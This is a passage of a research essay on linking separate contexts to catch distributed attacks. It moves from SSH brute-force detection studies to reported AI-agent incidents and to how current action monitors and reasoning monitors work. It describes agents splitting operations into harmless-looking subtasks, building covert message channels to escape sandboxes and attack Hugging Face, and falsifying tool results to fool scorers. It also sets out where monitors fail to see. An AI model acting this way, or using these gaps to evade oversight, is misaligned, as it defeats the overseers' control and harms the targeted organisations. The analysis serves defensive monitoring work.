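The best field evidence comes from the same laboratory. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) examined its remote logins from January 2005 to December 2012, which covered 2,243 servers and 4,364 valid users. Javed and Paxson looked for groups of machines that guessed passwords together, each making so few attempts that they looked like those of a user who had forgotten a password.

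They first removed the obvious attackers, meaning any outside machine with at least twenty failed logins and no successful ones on one server within an hour. That rule caught 7,476 machines, which together had made about 2.9 million attempts. Ordinary users logged in successfully with passwords only 1.4 million times in the same eight years.

For the rest, they counted the failed logins in each successive block of 100 attempts across the whole site. The laboratory had about five blocks a day. Without an attack, a block contained 7 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login had a 7% chance of failing, independent of the others, the standard deviation would have been only 2.55. Failures come in runs because somebody who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. A detector that assumed independence would have flagged many harmless runs as attacks.

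The detector then keeps a running total. If *Y*ₙ is the number of failures in block *n*,

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *Y*ₙ − 12),

and the detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 20. A normal block subtracts about 5, so the total stays near zero. If an attack adds ten failures to each block, the total rises by about 5 each time and passes 20 on the fifth block, after roughly a day.

The choice of 20 sets the balance between speed and false alarms. Javed and Paxson calculated the waiting times in blocks, and at five blocks a day they convert as follows:

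| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 blocks (about a month) | 3 blocks |
| 20 | 3,720 blocks (about two years) | 5 blocks |
| 30 | 99,548 blocks (about 55 years) | 7 blocks |

Each step down the table delays detection by less than half a day and makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. A monitor that judges each block separately cannot exchange a short delay for such a large reduction in false alarms.

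At a threshold of 20, these figures predict about four false alarms in eight years. Javed and Paxson write that they expected 16, or two a year, which seems to be a slip for one every two years. When they ran the detector on data with the attackers removed, it raised 12 false alarms, three times what the model predicts. This may be because one user's problems can continue from one block into the next, but 12 is still very little work for an analyst.

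As in Donoho and Jin's theory, this kind of alarm shows that an attack is under way but not who is responsible, so the second stage looks for the participants. It first rules out any pair of machine and username that has logged in successfully before, which removed about 100 pairs on a typical attack day. The researchers then searched the rest, partly by hand, for what they call "coordination glue", such as many outside machines trying the same small set of servers.

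The first stage flagged 99 periods, nine of them false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. The second stage wrongly flagged 37 harmless machines as attackers. For most attacks, the only evidence was that the machine never managed to log in, then or later, so these error counts assume that such machines were attackers. Nobody knows how many campaigns the detector missed. It could easily have missed any that made fewer than about 45 guesses a day across the whole site.

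### What needed a wider view

A detector on a single server would have missed all 35 campaigns, because the attacking machines made about two attempts per server per hour. Most of the campaigns were obvious across the whole site, though. In one, two outside machines each made over 20,000 guesses an hour, but no server received more than one or two of those guesses. Counting each outside machine's failures across all the servers would have exposed that campaign at once.

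Only three campaigns also escaped that simpler count, though a table in the paper marks a fourth as equally stealthy. In one, 1,734 machines attacked five servers for about a month, and each made fewer than six attempts an hour. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames that were all valid at the laboratory, so somebody had chosen the target in advance.

Detecting about nine in ten of the campaigns required joining records by a single shared identifier, the outside machine's address, while about one in ten required joining records from sources with nothing obvious in common. For AI agents, the equivalent of joining by address would be reading all of one account's sessions together, and the study suggests that this is worth doing before attempting anything harder. The proportions may differ for AI agents, because attackers in those years were mostly avoiding blocking software on individual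 servers and had little reason to hide from a site-wide count that few sites kept.

Two of the 35 campaigns broke in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed the first one. Sixteen of the 35 also appeared in records from at least one of four other sites, where on average about 70% of the attacking machines were the same. The campaign with the six valid usernames didn't appear elsewhere, so sharing information between organizations would have helped with the indiscriminate attacks but not with the most clearly targeted one.

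Joining log entries can also reveal an order that no single source shows. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, with at most 20 in any hour. Most addresses made only one or two attempts, but the usernames from all of them, sorted by time, ran through the alphabet. Employees who had forgotten their logins wouldn't produce that pattern.

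In *NOD* (2026), Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci returned to the question with much more data, covering 89 million login attempts on 1,077 machines at a North American research facility over 68 days. They reduced the log to 77,886 profiles, one for each outside address, recording the number of login attempts, usernames tried and machines targeted. They then measured how far each profile lay from the average, accounting for correlations among the three numbers. This first pass identified 5,186 unusual addresses, and a second pass over those identified 72 extreme ones.

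They set the cutoff so that 1% of profiles, about 780, would exceed it if the data followed a bell curve. The first pass flagged nearly seven times as many, so the data isn't close to a bell curve and the cutoff doesn't pick out the top 1%. The 72 extreme addresses were also the most active attackers, averaging about 222,000 attempts each, compared with about 1,100 for all addresses. An ordinary limit on failed logins would presumably have caught them.

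Abdollahi and colleagues want to find attackers whose similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but this ranking treats each address as one attacker. An address with an extreme profile wasn't necessarily working with any other, and the 1,734 machines in the earlier study's quietest large campaign might each have looked ordinary. Abdollahi and colleagues' map of which addresses tried which usernames on which machines is closer to evidence of coordination. They say they built the method to help investigators rather than to raise better alarms, so it doesn't replace the older study's detection results.

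### Where joined logs failed

The oldest complaint is the volume of alerts. There were 89 million attempts in 68 days, about 15 a second, and nearly all of them were worthless to an investigator. Joining logs helps only if it reduces what a person has to read, and the Berkeley detector did so by ignoring individual failures until their total changed. Javed's later detector, which looked for stolen passwords, raised two or three alarms a week, and the laboratory's staff judged about a tenth of them suspicious enough to ask the user. That workload is manageable, but about nine in ten alarms still gave the staff nothing to pursue, as one would expect from the base-rate formula when real thefts are so rare.

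Logs are also incomplete. Some of the laboratory's servers didn't report to the central log. For these, the researchers had only a record from the edge of the network that a connection had taken place, which didn't show the username or whether the login worked. Other entries gave a server's name instead of its address, so the researchers had to check two other sets of records to identify the machine. A gap does more damage in a joined record than in a single one. If the middle alert in a chain of three is missing, matching prerequisites leaves the other two unconnected.

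An intruder who controls a machine can often change its log. Staniford-Chen and colleagues warned that their prototype had no protection against someone replacing parts of it and needed safeguards for the messages between its parts. The usual remedy is to send each record to a separate system as soon as possible. The same applies to agents, because a transcript on a disk the agent can write to is weaker evidence than a copy it can't reach.

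Mismatched clocks cause a less obvious problem. GrIDS joins connections less than thirty seconds apart, so two machines whose clocks differ by forty seconds can make one worm look like two small, separate events. Clock errors that reverse the order of events are worse for causal tracing, because it rules out any influence from a file on a program that seems to have finished before the file existed. GrIDS's designers listed disruption of the network's time service among the prototype's weaknesses. They also conceded that it might miss a large attack that spread slowly, and widening the window to catch one would join more unrelated events.

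Causal graphs have the opposite problem of joining too much. BackTracker finds everything that *could have* affected a file, which is far more than what did. For example, a text editor that stays open all day might read 200 files and then write 50. The log doesn't show which of the 200 influenced which of the 50, so a cautious tracer has to draw 10,000 links. If another long-running program reads one of those 50 files, everything it writes afterward inherits all 200 possible causes. Researchers call this dependency explosion. After a few such steps, nearly every file on the machine appears to depend on nearly every other, and the graph no longer narrows an investigation.

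Designers respond by discarding links that are unlikely to matter, although this can also discard links that were part of an attack. HOLMES, for example, gives less weight to a connection if an intruder would have had to take over several separate programs to use it.

### From machines to agent instances

A network log shows that one computer contacted another, and the analyst has to work out why. An agent's transcript includes a reason in readable text, in the brief and sometimes in the model's reasoning. A language model might therefore judge whether one session's output supplies what another session needs, without an expert writing the prerequisites in advance. But whoever writes the briefs can choose neutral words, whereas the server itself records login failures.

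It is also easier to establish which agent started which worker, at least within one job. DIDS had to infer that "guest", "smith" and "root" were the same person. A scaffold starts its workers itself, so it can record where each one came from, for instance by attaching a trace identifier to every call. This advantage doesn't extend beyond the scaffold, so two accounts that each run half of a plan are as hard to connect as two outside machines.

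Short-lived workers have no history to check, and past logins were the best evidence for clearing innocent users at the Berkeley laboratory. On a typical attack day there, past logins cleared about 100 pairs of machine and user, while the check for mistyped usernames cleared fewer than two. The account behind a new worker may have a history, but many legitimate accounts are new or rarely used. Even at the laboratory, about half of the people who logged in from outside in 2015 did so on ten days or fewer.

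Shared software is also weaker evidence of a common attacker when the sessions come from AI agents. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, reasoned that an attacker who uses many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, so signs of shared software can connect the machines. But millions of honest users share the same model, and often the same scaffold, so two sessions that phrase a command in the same odd way may have only the model in common. Monitors that cluster transcripts by meaning have this problem too. Better evidence would be a detail the model wouldn't produce by itself, such as the same obscure server or the same customer file. The shared set of servers that identified most of the Berkeley attacks was similar evidence.

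The laboratory's attackers also had a limited number of machines and reused many of them across campaigns, so a defender who remembered old addresses could detect later attacks sooner. Starting another AI worker takes almost no effort, and opening another account usually takes less effort than taking over another computer. An attacker can therefore split a plan into smaller pieces, and a list of known bad accounts goes out of date sooner. Requiring payment details or identity checks could make new accounts harder to open, but would also burden honest users.

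The site-wide count is the method most worth copying, but it needs a suitable event to count. Failed logins suit it because they are easy to record, unambiguous and closely tied to password guessing. The nearest equivalent for agents may be a tool call that the scaffold refuses. A company could count refusals per hundred calls across all its workers and keep the same total. It would probably notice many workers testing the limits of their permissions, even if each did so only once. It wouldn't notice the invoice theft, because both workers had permission for everything they did.

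The count must also be compared against a stable normal rate. The laboratory's failure rate varied from year to year, but the model stayed useful because people forget passwords at a fairly steady rate. Refusal rates, like suspicion scores, could change with any new model or scaffold. A company would have to measure the normal rate again after each release, and if an attack began that same week, the refusals it caused could be counted as normal.

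Over-connected graphs are a worse problem for agents than for ordinary programs, because anything in an agent's context may influence every later action. If one agent reads 50 files and then makes 10 edits, a cautious tracer has to draw 500 links. Context isolation helps the investigator if ten workers each read five of the files and make one edit, because there are then only 50 links, provided the workers share no other files or messages. The benefit depends on how the work is split. If one worker reads all 50 files and sends a 200-word summary to the instance that makes the edits, all 500 links remain possible through that summary, which may not mention which file mattered.

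## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

By autumn 2025, people were splitting real attacks among AI agents, much as researchers do when they test monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published accounts of what their models did and how the companies found out.

### An operation in plausible pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each intrusion into tasks for Claude subagents, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients'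 defenses. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people mostly decided whether to move from one stage to the next.

Anthropic gives the date it detected the campaign but not the date the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. It says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying the targets. This sequence suggests that the initial detection exposed only part of the campaign and that investigators found the rest by linking sessions and accounts. Anthropic cites the tempo, volume and pattern of requests as evidence that the model worked largely alone, and it used Claude to analyze the data, but it doesn't say how investigators linked the accounts, which records they used or how many accounts there were.

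Anthropic first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate would have stood out on volume alone, but a software company with a few dozen parallel workers could also make several requests per second.

The campaign only partly fits the blind-spot argument. In the report's example of a database theft, Claude logs in with stolen credentials, copies account details, creates a hidden account for later use and sorts the results by intelligence value. The report describes this as one sequence lasting two to six hours but doesn't say how many sessions it took. A monitor that read even half of it would have had strong evidence of a break-in, unless it accepted the claim that this was defensive testing. Claude also kept running notes on each attack, listing stolen credentials and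 progress, so some sessions probably contained much of the plan. The false claim that the work was authorized testing may have hidden as much from monitors as splitting up the work did.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

A better example of harm that isn't visible in any single context came in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use of it, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The three had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

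Anthropic gives a sample prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The harm comes from hundreds of accounts sending variants of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Improving a monitor that reads one context at a time wouldn't help, because no individual context contains anything wrong.

The evidence that linked the accounts was mostly not in the prompts:

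| Campaign | Exchanges | What connected or identified the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

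Shared payment methods play the same role as the shared outside addresses at the Berkeley laboratory. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That shift is suggestive but would be weak evidence by itself, since honest customers also switch quickly to new models.

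Accounts linked by shared infrastructure can include people who have no part in the copying. The companies bought access from resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it linked wrongly or how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them, and it hasn't published the underlying records. It also has a stake in the story, because the story concerns its competitors and Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls.

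### A package repository becomes a channel

In both of those cases, people did the dividing. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company itself had separated its agents, and the agents undid the separation.

OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. An agent that succeeds gets a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software packages from Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how agents used Artifactory to exchange messages, reached the internet through it, and then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

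OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

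Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. Even if it can't send messages, the program can still leak data by writing it to a file the owner can read, encoding it in the size of the bill for its services, or slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson's remedy includes a rule that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined.

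Any service that one isolated agent can write to and another can read from is a channel between them, whatever its official purpose. If both agents can read and write, they can hold a conversation. Artifactory kept traces of what each agent requested, and other agents could see those traces. Wijk and colleagues understood that its makers had not designed it to keep users apart. Agents could post with only the permissions needed to install a package.

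Short entries didn't limit the channel much, because agents cut files into pieces and posted them one at a time. Nearly 5,900 files took up more than a million entries, or about 180 per file. A limit on message length, such as the 200 characters Hu and colleagues allowed in one of their designs, protects an agent only when combined with a limit on the number of messages.

The board let an agent's knowledge outlast its session and let agents act for one another, both of which separate contexts normally prevent. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget when another agent with the same task and far more budget appeared, so it passed on its notes. The successor then assigned work to others, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, because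 the results would help the others.

The agents had a reason to cooperate because no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

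Agents with separate contexts were also less independent than their number suggests, because they shared weights. Two of them apparently invented the same kind of personal mailbox about five hours apart, without either copying the other. Agents often understood terse messages that seem too sparse for an outsider to understand, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model. OpenAI found that the habit of improvising channels came partly from training. Agents in training had found such channels and earned rewards while using them, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply over one training run. Erasing a message board therefore doesn't remove the tendency to build another, because that tendency is in the weights.

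### Four warnings

Agents first left a message for each other in Artifactory on May 12, during training. People at OpenAI then had four chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
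| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual requests involving Artifactory's identities | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The handling of the June alert is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders already knew that separate agents were talking to each other through a shared service, but this changed nothing. Cross-context monitors exist to detect that kind of connection.

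OpenAI writes that during the July rebuild, neither the board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." The staff treated the problem as a break-in on one server. They closed the route the agents had used and wiped the old messages, but all the agents still shared the new server. Agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours after it came online and were exchanging messages again later that day.

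None of OpenAI's alerts fired during the attack itself, which lasted from July 11 to July 13, but Hugging Face noticed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that the company had detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. On July 17, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data.

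OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face by comparing evidence with the company. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account that the agents had used. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and a few shared identifiers were enough to connect it once OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

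During the July 19 delay between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store and took control of a machine that ran Artifactory. Agents based on a different model had regained administrator access that day with material that earlier agents had left in the repository. As with Dongol's single assistant, the problem was memory that outlives a session, but here it was on a larger scale. By the end of the cleanup, responders had disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

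### What one transcript would have shown

The blind-spot argument holds only if no single context reveals the plan, and in this incident many contexts revealed it. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". When Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. A similar search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

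A monitor of these agents would have needed the task description to recognize a violation, because almost everything an ExploitGym agent does looks like hacking. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw against the specified target. A monitor with those instructions could identify a command aimed at Hugging Face as a violation, even without seeing other agents' work or any of the reasoning.

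The agents on the board had to tell each other what they were doing in order to cooperate, so each agent's transcript also contains messages from the others. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, operators could withhold its purpose from each subagent. A distributed plan with no central orchestrator may therefore be easier to detect from a single context than one whose orchestrator writes briefs that hide the purpose.

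OpenAI tested two monitors on the incident after the fact. It reports that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews individual tool calls before they execute would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The second result is notable because that model comes close to a per-step monitor.

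OpenAI ran these tests on a known case that it had originally missed, and it gives no false positive rate for either monitor. It also acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve its searches for this kind of behavior. Paging someone helps only if they act, and the people who received the June alert had decided to let the run continue. Still, a competent monitor would be unlikely to miss hundreds of agents discussing how to get into another company's servers.

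Monitors mostly weren't reading these transcripts. OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had focused on the company's internal use of coding agents, and the alerts staff received came from tools that watch networks, servers and accounts. Missing coverage and poor escalation explain more of this failure than fragments hidden from monitors do.

That conclusion depends partly on how openly the agents reasoned. They worried a lot about a scorer reading their actions but seemed to assume it wouldn't read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may come from OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on models' reasoning, though they aren't sure. If agents learned to keep their aims out of their reasoning, a monitor could look for those aims only in their actions and messages.

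### What the joined records added

Someone reading a single transcript could see that an agent was breaking the rules, but not that 1,200 agents were on the board, that a few of them directed much of the work, or that over 90% of the 533 agents active there before the attack quickly joined it. How serious an incident is depends on those facts. If one agent tries a stolen password, the appropriate response is to end that run, but several hundred agents with a division of labor call for stopping everything.

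Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the organization by combining about 1,300 transcripts with a copy of the board. For any message, they could look for the transcript of the agent that posted it and the transcripts of agents that read it. They used this method to trace one line of experiments. One agent proposed it, a coordinator took it up a day later and appointed other agents to find volunteers, and one volunteer's test worked. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to that coordinator.

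The work shows how easily such a reconstruction can go wrong. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. At first they weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. They also mistook "PHASEONE", part of the coordinator's name, for a stage in a project until their third visit. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that used the board for other purposes. The larger set came from a search for the board's location.

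Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This cost about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

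A monitor could spend far less than $300 per transcript, because that figure covered answering seven broad questions about motives, methods and organization, and repeating some of the analysis as more data arrived. Finding the participants cost much less. Once the investigators knew where the board was, a plain text search found 1,196 transcripts, and a later check of 100 random messages indicated that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

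Looking at the repository would have taken even less work. The agents combined the parts of their plan on a server that OpenAI owned. The copy of the relevant storage area held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the message board. Based on a sample, Wijk and colleagues believe that over 90% of the other entries also came from agents trying to cheat, and that under 5% looked like normal use. Anyone who opened a few dozen entries at random would probably have seen that something was badly wrong. Random checks like this wouldn't work for a service that also carries a lot of honest traffic, or for agents that hide their messages better.

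### Whether the records were true

Some agents falsified the recorded results of their own tool calls to try to deceive the automated scorer. The two reports disagree about the extent of this. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

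Both statements could be true. OpenAI may keep another log besides the transcripts it handed over. It may count a log as unaffected if the log faithfully records what a tool returned, even when that output was false. Or it may not have observed the cases that the investigators found. Neither report settles this. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They guess that if OpenAI had used a scoring model, it would have read transcripts like the ones they had, which fits poorly with OpenAI's account.

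The practical damage seems to have been small. All the alterations the investigators noticed were obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. They found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries, although many wanted to. But their search missed some alterations they knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably above 7%. Skillful alterations would be the hardest to find. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automated graders and showed little interest in deceiving human reviewers.

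Even small alterations matter for a cross-context monitor, because it relies on each record being accurate about its own part. As with network logs, the remedy is a second record that the agent can't reach. The message board only partly served as one here, because agents had gained far-reaching control of the servers around it on July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone changed the board in between, but they can't rule it out.

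### What outsiders could not examine

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the May messages and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for repair. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild in early July. The account of the first three warnings, including the June 27 decision to let the run continue, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and no independent party has examined why staff made that decision.

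OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their findings. OpenAI was generous in some ways, inviting them back twice, raising their usage limits tenfold and supplying a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first.

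Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The prompt would help other developers judge whether their own agents might behave the same way. OpenAI found that its production instructions and scaffold could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so the incident is a poor guide to how often deployed agents do this.

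None of these reports can give a recall or false positive rate, because each begins with a case that somebody noticed. Nearly all the alarms they describe came from large-scale or conspicuous activity: an attack that went on too long, prompts repeated tens of thousands of times, a sweep of the network, a server that failed under the load. Ten agents that exchanged a few messages a day and never overloaded anything might not have set off any of these alarms.

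## What deployed systems record, and how separate contexts can be linked

Whether anyone would notice those ten quiet agents today depends on what the monitors in current products read. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a second model to review a coding agent's riskier actions before they run, and both have described the input that model receives.

### One request at the edge of the sandbox

If the user has switched on Auto-review, a separate model can answer in the user's place when a Codex agent asks to do something its sandbox forbids, such as contacting a new network address. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks for more information,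 but rarely does.

The reviewer therefore judges one action against one session, and most actions never reach it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.

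In the invoice theft, the first worker reads the payment details and writes them to a file in the shared working directory. If the sandbox allows both actions, nobody reviews them. The second worker then asks to upload the file, and the reviewer sees this request alongside a brief that calls the file a "test file". The reviewer could open the file and find the payment details, but nothing in the transcript gives it a reason to. OpenAI doesn't say whether a worker's reviewer also sees the orchestrator's conversation, which might give it a reason to check.

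In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user allowed, and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe a test that divides a plan among workers. They warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that strategically hides its intent, because it could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

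### Checks at both ends of a handoff

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's classifier checks shell commands, web requests and the creation of workers, but not file reads and edits inside the project. The classifier isn't given the agent's own messages, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which may contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions.

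As a result, the classifier sometimes can't trace where the agent's information came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

When an orchestrator delegates to a worker, its brief takes the place of the user's message in the worker's session, so anything in the brief looks authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the brief with the user's request, and it can block the handoff. When the worker finishes, the classifier checks the worker's full action history. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning, but the orchestrator still receives the results.

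The first of these checks would have a good chance of stopping an orchestrator that decided on its own to send a file to a stranger. It would help less if the user had asked the orchestrator to send it. The second check covers one worker's history, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that history is still available when the next worker returns, so it is unclear whether any single check would cover both the reading and the sending.

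The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A worker's classifier may be especially prone to this mistake because its evidence of consent is a brief that another model wrote. Anthropic didn't publish separate figures for the handoff checks.

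Human approval is a weak alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

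Anthropic also commissioned 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about two thirds of the successes. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but comparing the two Codex modes is still informative because both use the same model.

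### Whole runs and many accounts

OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning covers more of a run. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has extended it from internal coding to the training and evaluation of frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors read available reasoning, tool actions and "sequences of activity". OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

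These rules mostly address the June decision to let a suspicious run continue. The item relevant to the blind spot is a planned list of escalation triggers, which includes "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". OpenAI was still developing that list when it published its report, and didn't explain how a monitor would recognize coordination between runs or whether a "sequence" can extend beyond one run.

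OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of internal monitoring, followed by a human response. The layers are probes on a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models scale, which may make the probes more important. The researchers studied how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it does write, both of which are imperfect proxies for monitorability. If the forecast is right, a monitor that follows actions and data would be less affected than one that reads reasoning.

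Anthropic can search hundreds of millions of stored transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including workers' logs. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

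The second pass would have cost about $2.8 billion at the $300 per transcript that the outside investigators spent on OpenAI's incident, so Claude must have read each transcript far less closely than they did. The first pass also looked for a recognizable sign in each transcript, and a distributed plan might not leave one.

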